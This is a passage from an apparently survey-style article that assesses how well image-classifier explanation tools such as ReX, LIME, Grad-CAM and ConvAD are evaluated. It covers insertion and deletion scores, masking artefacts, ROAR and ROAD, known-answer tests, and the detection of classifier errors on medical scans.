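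The paper's introduction is more favourable, putting the average size at 3% to 5% of the image and reporting that ReX outperforms the other tools on insertion. Neither statement is true of the ViT, for which ReX's sets averaged between 14% and 22% of the image, depending on the collection. The discussion of results does note that the ViT needs larger sets. It also reports that LIME slightly outperforms ReX on ECSSD, with 0.73 of its explanation inside the human outline against 0.72 for ReX. Those figures are the insertion areas, and the shares inside the outline were 0.55 and 0.53.

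An insertion area above 1 means that the classifier was, on average, more confident in the partly revealed images than in the whole photograph. Chockler and colleagues explain that a good ranking leaves the pixels that count against the label until last. But the formula gives a higher score to a ranking that pushes the confidence well above its original level than to one that restores it exactly.

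Kernel SHAP's poor results are probably weak evidence about Shapley values. On the ImageNet photographs, its insertion and deletion areas were almost equal for each network, for example 0.25 and 0.26 on the ResNet50. A random ranking would also give nearly equal areas if both curves used the same masking value, because a random half of the pixels is equally informative whether it is reached by adding or removing pixels. Chockler and colleagues suggest that the method may not suit images. Alternatively, the default settings may query too few masked images to rank so many pixels.

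Kernel SHAP can also serve as a rough baseline for overlap. On the "Photobombing" images with the ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the pasted patch, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM. Kernel SHAP scored 92% on all three networks. If its ranking was nearly random, 92% is about what chance would give, which implies that the patches cover about 8% of the image. In that case, ReX did somewhat better than chance at avoiding the patch, while LIME and Grad-CAM did worse.

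Measuring overlap with the object gave mixed results on the ResNet50. On Pascal VOC, 64% of ReX's explanation lay inside the human-drawn outline, twice Grad-CAM's share, while on ECSSD, Grad-CAM and LIME scored slightly higher than ReX. Chockler and colleagues defend this measure on the grounds that the outline shows what a person would find acceptable. But they also write that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses even if it is not intuitive to a human. Such an explanation could score badly for overlap.

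### Is a low deletion area a good sign?

ReX did much worse on deletion. On ImageNet with the ResNet50, its area was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP had the lowest area in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is not a sound measure of an explanation's quality. The starfish photograph in which they found four sufficient sets had an excellent insertion area of 0.97, but a deletion area of 0.32. Deleting one set leaves the others, so the classifier's confidence stays high for a long time. A photograph of a bison with only one important region had a deletion area of 0.10. They attribute the difference to the photographs, not to the quality of the explanations.

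That is a good reason not to compare deletion areas between photographs, but it does not explain the differences between tools, which all ranked the pixels of the same photographs. Chockler and colleagues add that a tool can keep the area low only by discarding its information about the other sufficient sets, so that deletion breaks them up almost at random.

The bus example contradicts this. A ranking that starts with A and C removes the label in two steps because those regions include one from each sufficient set, {C} and {A, B}. The best ranking starts with a small necessary set for deletion and a small sufficient set for insertion. Deletion thus tests a property that ReX explanations are not claimed to have, but the result still matters to anyone who wants to know what the label depends on.

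A stronger reason to doubt GradientSHAP's low areas is that gradient-based tools produced diffuse explanations in this comparison. Masking many scattered pixels can make an image so unfamiliar that the classifier's confidence drops sharply, regardless of what those pixels showed. GradientSHAP's insertion area in the same test was only 0.65, so its highest-ranked pixels were not especially good at restoring the classifier's confidence in the label.

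### Does a small set mean a faithful one?

Chockler and colleagues call size a robust measure of quality, because a smaller set contains less extraneous information. However, their comparison does not show that ReX's sets are more faithful than the others. ReX's last step produced every tool's final set, so all of the sets are sufficient by construction. A LIME set that covers 6.5% of a photograph and a ReX set that covers 3.3% are each enough to produce the label on the background used. ReX's set is smaller because its ranking restored the label sooner.

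ReX also had an advantage in this comparison because it builds its ranking with the same test that the last step applies, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients were designed for other purposes. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with testing whether a map's scores add up to the change in the model's output, because methods that guarantee this by design pass trivially.

The same caution applies to insertion and deletion areas, because a method can optimise them directly. Møller and colleagues train a second network to rank pixels so that revealing any number of the top-ranked ones restores as much of the output as possible. Their method, Ra-NEM, was more faithful on average by these measures than the methods they compared it with. Its good results on measures that its training did not target, such as the stability of its explanations, are better evidence of quality.

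Insertion areas are also limited for short explanations because they score a complete ranking of the pixels, while a ReX user sees only the set extracted from that ranking. Møller and colleagues note that methods that return a set are less suited to these curves because such methods do not rank every pixel. The sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness can be computed for the set itself, but Chockler and colleagues report neither.

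A search for the smallest possible set could also return a misleading one. A smaller piece of the tennis player's shorts that still produced "racket" would have scored better for size without being any more faithful. And if a ViT needs more of an image than a ResNet50 does, its explanation should be larger. Size is informative only when comparing sets that pass the same test for the same image and network, because it then shows how much unnecessary material each set contains.

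### Tests with a known answer

Another way to test explanation methods is to build a problem whose right explanation is known in advance. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses formulae that combine true and false values with operators such as AND and OR. The bus example, C OR (A AND B), is one such formula.

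The researchers generated ten random formulae for each number of variables from 3 to 10. They placed each formula's variables among 12 inputs, so the remaining inputs were irrelevant. They then trained networks to reproduce each formula without error, ran the explanation tools on every possible combination of input values, and compared the tools' scores with each variable's exact degree of responsibility. A program can compute these degrees quickly if each variable appears only once in the formula. For other formulae, the researchers had to go through the full truth table.

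Their measure of error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of scores are distributed in the same proportions and rises as the proportions differ. B-ReX, a version of ReX for inputs like these, had the lowest divergence for every number of variables. The results for ten variables were:

| Tool | Formulae with AND and OR | Formulae that also use NOT and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
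| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Formulae with NOT or XOR can be non-monotonic, as image classifiers are. The two methods based on Shapley values did much worse on these formulae.

The main weakness of this test is that it scores tools against the quantity B-ReX was built to approximate. In the bus formula with every input true, responsibility gives A, B and C a third of the total each, while Shapley values give them 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Both calculations are correct, but the divergence between them is about 0.06 or 0.08, depending on the base of the logarithm. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from different definitions of importance, not from errors by the tools.

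Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also repeated an older test with a different standard. A variable counts as relevant if changing it would change the value of the part of the formula that contains it, and a tool succeeds if its highest-ranked variables are exactly the relevant ones. B-ReX succeeded in at least about 99% of cases for formulae that used only AND, only OR or only XOR. For (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄), it succeeded in 64%, compared with 77% for Saliency, which uses the plain gradient, and 73% for DeepLift. Both of those methods need access to the network's internals, and B-ReX still did better than the other tools that need only queries. This test is more persuasive evidence for B-ReX because the standard does not come from B-ReX itself.

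It is uncertain how far these results apply to images. B-ReX hides a variable by setting it to "Unassigned", a third value besides true and false. Pixels have no such neutral value, so a masked pixel still has a colour that the classifier may respond to.

Known-answer tests for images therefore control the classifier's training data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses silhouettes made from artificial pictures of birds with six kinds of part, such as beak, wings and tail. The training pictures include birds with parts missing, so removing a part does not produce an image unlike those used in training. The paper defines the true importance of a part as the fall in the classifier's output when that part alone is removed.

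Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this is better than checking whether an explanation reproduces the model's output, because several inconsistent explanations can reproduce it equally well. They report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested across silhouettes, tables and time series. However, their standard, like the but-for test, can miss a part that matters when another part is also enough for the label. With the confidences in the bus example, A would have an importance of 0.15 and C only 0.05, although C alone is enough for the label and A is not.

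An explanation's overlap with an object's outline is a fairer test when researchers know that the classifier uses that object. One experiment in *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the neural network with a formula that returns the visible share of the object's pixels, so the outline is the right answer by definition. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds differ between training and test pictures, so it is reasonable to assume, though not certain, that the network relies on the shapes. *XAI-Units* (2025) includes a similar test and adds a three-pixel border to each shape, because a network may detect the edge from just outside it.

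*Feature salience* (2026) warns that such tests overrate explanation methods when the planted feature stands out visually, as an artificial lesion in a medical scan may. A method that only highlights conspicuous areas would then find the right pixels even if its scores had little to do with how the classifier used them.

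## Does hiding pixels distort the result?

Most of the tests described so far use images with some pixels masked. A sufficient pixel set that covers 4% of a photograph is tested on an image that is 96% blank, and a classifier's training data contain few or no such images. The image is out of distribution, so good accuracy on ordinary photographs is no guide to how the classifier will label it. The classifier has to return some label even for a blank image. When 4% of the pixels restore the label "ladybug", this may reflect how the classifier handled the photograph, or only how it handles blank images with a small coloured patch.

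No masking value avoids the problem entirely, because a masked pixel must still have some value. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026), a paper on sound classifiers, explains that masking can only replace part of an input, not remove it. The output therefore depends on both what was kept and what was filled in.

### Crossword puzzles and mazes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered parts of ImageNet photographs with black patches of 16 by 16 pixels and ran a ResNet50 on them. It labelled a partly covered flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. With a quarter of the image covered, most of its new labels had little to do with the picture. When they covered half of every photograph at random, the labels were concentrated in a few classes,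 such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was responding to the pattern of black squares, an effect they call missingness bias.

This bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet50 with eight masking colours and compared the highest-scoring regions for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed little more than random ones would. They then masked the regions that LIME ranked highest, and the label changed about as quickly as when they masked regions LIME had chosen for a different network, or regions chosen at random. A deletion test of this kind could not distinguish a real explanation of the ResNet50 from a random one.

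Vision transformers (ViTs) can avoid this problem because they process an image as separate patches, called tokens. A researcher can drop the tokens for the hidden region instead of painting it black. When Jain and colleagues did this, the network kept its original label much longer, and LIME's explanations did better than random ones in the same test. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of images that ViTs still classify correctly after tokens are dropped, while a ResNet50 mislabels the masked versions. But dropping tokens requires changing how the network runs, which isn't possible for someone who can only send it queries.

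### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) showed in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* how few pixels the convolutional networks of the time needed to classify an image. Their search starts from the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the model's confidence least. This only requires querying the model, but an ImageNet photograph would take about 4 billion queries, so they used gradients for large images instead.

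The first test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. Sets of pixels that kept the confidence at 99% or more covered less than 5% of the image on average, or about 50 pixels. A small network called ResNet20 classified 92.5% of the full test images correctly. It was equally accurate when the search left only 5% of each image, and slightly more confident on average. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as chance. Four people who looked at 100 of the reduced images classified 19% correctly.

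On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the borders of the photograph. The pixels it needed for a pizza followed the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were sky.

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. In their view, these pixel patterns are real regularities in the dataset. A network that relies on them could do well on the test images and fail on photographs from elsewhere.

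The other possibility is that the masking creates the effect. For one CIFAR-10 image, the search tries about half a million maskings and always keeps the one that gives the highest confidence. If a network behaves erratically on nearly blank images, the search is likely to exploit that, much like a search for adversarial examples. The resulting set of pixels would then reveal little about how the network classified the original photograph.

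### Do the tiny sets contain real information?

To test whether the patterns were real, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on the reduced images, so nearly blank images were not out of distribution for them. A new ResNet20 classified 92.5% of the reduced test images correctly, compared with 50% for one trained and tested on random pixels. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for one trained on full images. The reduced images therefore contain information about the class.

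However, the information may lie in which pixels were kept rather than in their colours. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on black-and-white masks that showed only which pixels a heat map had ranked highest. The network still identified the class of CIFAR-10 images with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

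Carter and colleagues' own figures suggest that something similar happened in their experiment. They also trained networks on pixels that a different network had selected:

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | Accuracy of other networks trained on its 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 92.5%, VGG16 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | ResNet20 94.9%, VGG16 94.9% |
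| VGG16 | 93.7% | ResNet20 92.1%, ResNet18 92.6% |

The accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels. ResNet20 reached 94.9% accuracy with the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected, higher than the 92.5% it reached with whole photographs. Masking cannot add information about what a photograph shows, so the most likely explanation is that the choice of pixels encoded ResNet18's own answer, which the search was designed to preserve.

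Normally trained networks did poorly on images that had been reduced for a different network. One ResNet18 classified its own reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same images, and a ResNet20 and a VGG16 did little better. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains many different patterns and that each network learns its own. But the search would also produce this result if it were exploiting the quirks of one network.

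Another experiment by Carter and colleagues fits both readings. They set a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both the training and test images. The sufficient sets became larger, and the ResNet20's accuracy on a set of corrupted images rose from 69% to 75%. They suggest that the missing pixels disrupted the spurious patterns. Alternatively, tiny sets may be harder to find once a network has learned to classify images with missing pixels.

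The retraining evidence is therefore weaker than it looks, and each of the two readings may be right for different images. Bamboo tends to appear with pandas, so a network could easily rely on it in full photographs. There is less reason to think that a network relies on 50 scattered pixels that no other network recognises.

The size of a set is not a reliable sign of a wrong label either. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for wrong labels than for correct ones, while *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports larger sets for wrong labels in all 15 networks tested. For one ConvNeXt network, the sets averaged 12.2% of the image when the label was wrong and 7.5% when it was right. The two studies used different networks and search methods. Carter and colleagues also required a minimum confidence, whereas the later study required only that the label stay the same.

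### ROAR: remove the pixels and retrain

Researchers can also use retraining to score heat maps. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how much of the performance drop in a deletion test comes from lost information and how much from unfamiliar images. Their method, ROAR, replaces the pixels that a heat map ranks highest with the average colour in both the training and the test images, then trains a new network from scratch. If the heat map marked important pixels, the new network should be less accurate.

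When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced, the accuracy of a ResNet50 trained on normal images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet50 trained on images altered in this way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, and the original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

An artificial dataset shows how misleading a test without retraining can be. Only four of its 16 features carried information, and Hooker and colleagues used the worst possible ranking, removing the 12 useless features first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

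Under ROAR, three common heat-map methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both score several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

However, ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the heat map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises pandas by the bamboo. A heat map that correctly marks the bamboo could score badly, because the new network can learn to recognise the panda itself. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ and that accuracy may not fall if another feature carries the same information. ROAR therefore partly measures what the dataset contains, but an auditor usually wants to know what one particular classifier does.

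### ROAD, and a flaw that remains

The leak that Rong and colleagues found also distorts ROAR. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map marks the object, so ROAR covers it with a patch of average colour. The retrained network can then get the correct answer from the patch's position. Its accuracy stays high, so the good heat map gets a bad score.

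Their alternative, ROAD, makes the patch harder to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

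Rong and colleagues ranked eight heat-map methods on CIFAR-10 by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed masking value and 0.61 with the new filling. The new filling also made rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original classifier. Scoring one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

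These results show that the scores became more consistent, but they could still be wrong. The filling is also poorly suited to sufficient pixel sets. If only one small patch of a photograph is visible, averaging neighbours would spread its colours over the rest of the image, so the background would no longer be neutral.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a flaw in both tests. They blurred heat maps with a standard filter that uses neither the image nor the classifier. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, even though it cannot add information about the classifier and so should not improve the score.

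The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. Removing a random half of the pixels from bird photographs left a retrained network 71% accurate, but removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels, while a large hole can hide a whole bird. This may partly explain the earlier success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods appeared to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each heat map is alongside its score, but don't advise abandoning either test.

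### Switching off parts of the network

The masking value affects ReX's sets as well. By default, ReX replaces masked pixels with zero after the image has been rescaled for the network, so the masked area is not necessarily black. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* concedes that nearly every masked image ReX creates is out of distribution. It argues that the networks still cope well, and cites as evidence that ReX's sets almost always overlap the outline a person drew around the object.

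Two of its three authors later published counterexamples in *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025). *Activation-Deactivation* used four masking values to extract sufficient sets for a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat. An EfficientNet-V2, a convolutional network, labelled all four sets "ibex", but none included any part of the animal. The sets for a platypus also included no part of the animal.

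These pictures alone don't prove that the sets are wrong, since a network might recognise an ibex by the rocks around it. Stronger evidence comes from how much the sets change with the masking value. When only the masking value changed, two ReX sets for the same ImageNet photograph had an average intersection over union of 0.37 to 0.52, depending on the network. On Pascal VOC, the average was below 0.3. A large part of each set therefore depends on the masking value as well as on the photograph and the classifier.

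Chanchal and colleagues propose hiding pixels inside the network instead of in the image. A convolutional network computes each value in a layer from a small window of the previous layer. Their algorithm, ConvAD, carries the mask through the network along with the image. At each position, it calculates what share of the window is visible. If the share does not exceed a threshold, it sets the network's value there to zero, so that the hidden pixels have no further effect. They prove that the output is unchanged when nothing is hidden. LayerMask, an earlier method with a similar aim, lacks this guarantee.

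ConvAD doesn't completely remove the problem. A window on the edge of the visible area still mixes in some hidden pixels, which Chanchal and colleagues call leakage. They test with a threshold of zero and describe it as the strictest setting, but by their own definition it switches off the fewest positions. Zero is also a replacement value, although applied inside the network. A layer that consists mostly of zeros may differ as much from the later layers' usual inputs as a mostly blank image does from the first layer's.

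### Robustness and transferability

Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three convolutional networks, with 150 photographs from each of three collections. They compared it with LayerMask and four masking values: the minimum, maximum, average and zero. The confidence threshold γ determined how much of the original confidence a set had to keep, from no minimum up to 90%.

The main measure is robustness, β, the share of backgrounds on which a set of pixels keeps its label. Each set was pasted onto 100 solid-coloured backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes. ConvAD's sets were the most robust in most cases, and their average robustness was 30% to 40% higher than that of the other methods' sets. No masking value was best in every case. For one network, the minimum and maximum values gave similar results on the two ImageNet collections, while zero worked best on Pascal VOC.

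Robustness was much lower on real photographs. Even with γ at 0.9, ConvAD's sets kept their label on only about 20% of them. Chanchal and colleagues explain that the classifier also labels a solid background, but its confidence is spread almost evenly over all the classes, so a small patch can easily change the result. In a photograph of a dog, the inserted pixels have to outweigh strong evidence for "dog". A low β therefore shows that a set of pixels is rarely enough to produce its label when something else is in the picture, but the set may still have been important in its own photograph.

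Transferability is the share of sets that keep their label when a different network classifies them. ConvAD's sets transferred up to 22% better than the others. Good transfer is evidence that a set does not depend on the quirks of one network, which was the main doubt about Carter and colleagues' tiny sets. Chanchal and colleagues take it as a sign that a set contains features that truly distinguish the class, and not shortcuts. It is weaker evidence for this, because networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut. For example, a set of bamboo pixels might well transfer between networks as "giant panda".

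With ReX's ranking, ConvAD's sets on ImageNet were also larger than those from any of the four masking values, which could account for part of their advantage. These are the average sizes with γ at 0.9:

| Network | Four masking values | ConvAD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 11% to 22% of the image | 24% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 17% to 19% | 27% |
| RegNetY | 6% to 10% | 16% |

A larger piece of the original photograph should keep its label more often, whatever the method. Chanchal and colleagues make this point about a version of LayerMask, whose sets transferred well because they covered most of the image. ConvAD's robustness advantage over the four masking values was clearest on EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY, where its sets were also much larger than the sets those values produced. However, when Chanchal and colleagues checked how much of each set they could delete without losing the label or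 the required confidence, they found little surplus in ConvAD's sets. Comparing sets of equal size would show how much of the improvement comes from ConvAD itself.

ConvAD needs access to the network's internals, and the current version works only on convolutional networks. It therefore lacks the main advantage of ReX, which is that ReX needs only queries.

### Checks that need only queries

A user who can only query the classifier can send it a blank image filled with each candidate masking value and record the labels. If a blank image already gets the label in question, that masking value is useless for testing sufficiency. The user can also check partly masked images. If many different photographs are labeled "crossword puzzle" once they are half masked, the classifier is responding to the mask.

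Some masking values are less disruptive than others. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses the median colour of the training images to reduce the artefacts that masking with zeros can cause, but a large area of uniform colour is still unusual. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours filling the gap with plausible content from a generator. This keeps the image realistic, but the result depends on a second black box.

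*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* warns that choosing the masking value with the best faithfulness score is circular, because an explanation scores higher when it uses the same filling as the test. It is safer to test a set with several masking values and report how many of them preserve the label. Each extra test of a finished set takes one query, whereas running ReX again with a new masking value could take thousands.

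Another option is to correct the classifier's scores for masked images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) introduces MCal, which does this with a simple linear correction. MCal can be applied to any kind of model, but it requires the scores and not just the top label. According to the paper, a linear correction may not be enough for some kinds of model.

Requiring a minimum confidence, as in Kelly and Chockler's δ-confident sets, excludes pixel sets whose class ranks first only because every other class scores even lower. This makes the sets larger. On the ResNet50, with zero as the masking value, they grew from 3% of the image with no minimum to 11% with γ at 0.9. But a threshold cannot rule out artefacts, since Carter and colleagues' tiny sets had a confidence of at least 99%.

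The user can also measure β by pasting the set into real photographs of other classes. With 100 photographs and a β of 20%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The result needs a baseline, such as the rate for a piece of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the original photograph. If that piece produces the label almost as often, there is little special about the set.

Finally, the user can mask only the pixels in the set. If the set covers 4% of the image, the other 96% is unchanged, so the test image is much closer to an ordinary photograph than the one used to test sufficiency. If the confidence drops sharply, and masking other areas of the same size and shape has little effect, the classifier probably used those pixels. If the confidence doesn't drop, the set may have been an artefact of masking, or the photograph may contain other evidence that is enough for the label.

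## Do these explanations help people find a classifier's flaws?

A faithful explanation can still be of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a label. That person may want to catch a wrong label on one image, or to find a fault that affects many, such as a network's reliance on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Researchers have tested explanations on both tasks, though often with a computer in place of the person.

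### Can the size of a set warn of a wrong label?

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 networks from five families. The average sufficient set ranged from about 5% of the image to 25%, depending on the network. Only 500 of the photographs came with correct labels, so the comparison of right and wrong answers rests on those. Each range covers three networks:

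| Family | Set size, right label | Set size, wrong label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 4.8% to 7.5% | 6.1% to 12.2% | 88% to 89% |
| EVA | 5.2% to 6.8% | 6.5% to 9.0% | 89% |
| ViT | 9.8% to 15.4% | 11.1% to 17.0% | 87% to 90% |
| ResNet152 | 13.0% to 13.7% | 15.5% to 18.7% | 83% to 84% |
| Inception | 22.4% to 24.6% | 26.1% to 27.1% | 80% to 84% |

In every network, sets were larger on average for wrong labels than for correct ones. But the less accurate network families also have larger sets in general, so pooling all the networks would exaggerate the difference. After adjusting for this, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake estimate the difference at 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4.

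They suggest checking after each classification whether the size of the set is typical of right or wrong answers. They did not test this, and concede that such a small difference may have little practical value. A rough calculation supports their caution. The 15 networks gave about 1,000 wrong answers and 6,500 right ones, so a standard error of 0.4 implies that set sizes vary by around 12 points from image to image. If sizes followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen wrong answer would have a larger set than a randomly chosen right one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The check might work better for the ConvNeXt network, whose sets averaged 12.2% for wrong answers and 7.5% for right ones, but that network made only about 60 errors.

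The position of the set may not help people find flaws either. An EVA network and a ConvNeXt network had very similar sets for a photograph that ImageNet labels "home theater", even though EVA classified it as "home theater" and ConvNeXt classified it as "television".

Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for wrong labels on CIFAR-10 at every confidence threshold they tried. This is surprising because their networks were less confident in wrong labels, which should have made the sets larger. A user would therefore need labelled images to find out whether wrong labels have smaller or larger sets for a particular classifier and search method.

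Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the size of an explanation can warn of a wrong answer. Their explanations are sets of pixels, with a formal guarantee that slight changes to all the other pixels cannot alter the label. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the sets averaged 177 of the 784 pixels for right answers and 399 for wrong ones. A program that used both set size and the network's confidence told right answers from wrong ones with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs. Guessing would score about 50%, because they had collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

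These results are more encouraging, but they don't show how much set size tells us beyond the network's confidence. If slight changes can overturn a label, its guaranteed set must be large, so set size partly measures how close the network was to giving another answer, much as confidence does. The method also needs the network's weights and took between half a minute and four minutes per image on the digit and traffic-sign networks, whereas most queries already return a confidence score.

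### Heat maps at a new hospital

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) directly tested whether explanations help flag a classifier's errors beyond what its confidence already reveals. They trained a convolutional network and a ViT on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then ran them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false.

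Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly each Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP map concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of the map's total score that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. A map with 80% of its score in a chest that fills half the image gets 1.6, and an evenly spread map gets 1.

They then measured how often a randomly drawn correct report would score higher than a randomly drawn false one. With the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps, the rate was 48% at the original hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. With the ViT's, it was between 52% and 54%. Confidence, measured as the distance from the network's decision threshold, did better at every site, with rates of 61% to 69%.

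Adding the Grad-CAM score to a warning system based on confidence never helped noticeably, and it made the convolutional network's warnings worse in Hanoi. At the original hospital, false reports were slightly more common when the maps concentrated on the chest, and the warning system had learned this pattern. In Hanoi the pattern was reversed. Keeping only the half of the Hanoi reports with the highest confidence reduced the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%.

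The one exception came when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the system with labels from the new hospital. The maps then improved the detection of findings that the networks had missed, most clearly at Stanford. But a hospital that has just installed a classifier may not have such labels.

Measuring how much a map concentrates on the chest is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgment, because a radiologist would look at where in the chest the map points. But a radiologist who distrusted every misplaced map would reject many correct reports. At Stanford, the hottest point of the convolutional network's map lay outside the radiologists' outline for 31% of the findings the network had correctly reported.

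### Brain tumours and strokes

Tests of ReX on medical scans have mostly measured overlap with a doctor's outline. Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, compared it with four other tools on a ResNet50 that looks for tumours in slices of brain scans. One of their scores was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the explanation and the outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. This score ignores how far a misplaced explanation lies from the tumour, so their main score was a "penalised" version. It averages the Dice coefficient with two other numbers, one for how close the explanation is to the outline and one for how similar they are in size:

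| Tool | Penalised Dice coefficient | Dice coefficient | Separate areas per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.16 | 2.4 |

*Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) repeats the Dice coefficients for ReX and Grad-CAM and concludes that every tool had limitations. Some of these came from how the tools work. RISE often highlighted the front of the head because its random masks almost never covered that area and 77% of the masked scans were still labelled "tumour". Some of ReX's pixel sets had a straight edge that cut through the tumour, because the search stopped as soon as a square box contained enough of it. A doctor could take this edge to mean that the classifier had ignored the rest of the tumour.

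Other odd explanations seem to have exposed a fault in the classifier. Several tools, including ReX, sometimes marked the patient's eyeballs. Blake and colleagues think the network treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, perhaps because both eyeballs and tumours have sharp edges. If so, these explanations were faithful and useful, even though both versions of the Dice coefficient penalise them.

The study does not show whether any tool helps a doctor notice a classifier's error, because every label it explained was correct. Blake and colleagues left out the healthy slices and 118 slices with tumours that the classifier had missed.

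In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended ReX to three-dimensional scans and tested it on a classifier that separates stroke patients from healthy people with 97% accuracy. When they masked parts of the scan with zeros, the explanation lay close to the damaged tissue. When they used patches from a healthy person's scan instead, the explanation lay in a different part of the brain. They suggest that the classifier may rely on a complex set of regions, but say this needs further testing.

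The stroke scans apparently came from one public collection and the healthy scans from another, so the classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart. Navaratnarajah and colleagues aligned all the scans to a common template to reduce such differences, but alignment would not remove differences in image quality. An auditor who chose zeros because the result matched the damaged tissue could miss this problem.

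### Repairing a classifier with edited images

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use counterfactual images both to find a false cue and to remove it. Their method, CFKD, repeats these steps:

1. Use SCE, the generator-based method described earlier, to edit a training image until the classifier changes its label.
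2. Show the original and the edit to a "teacher", who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier.

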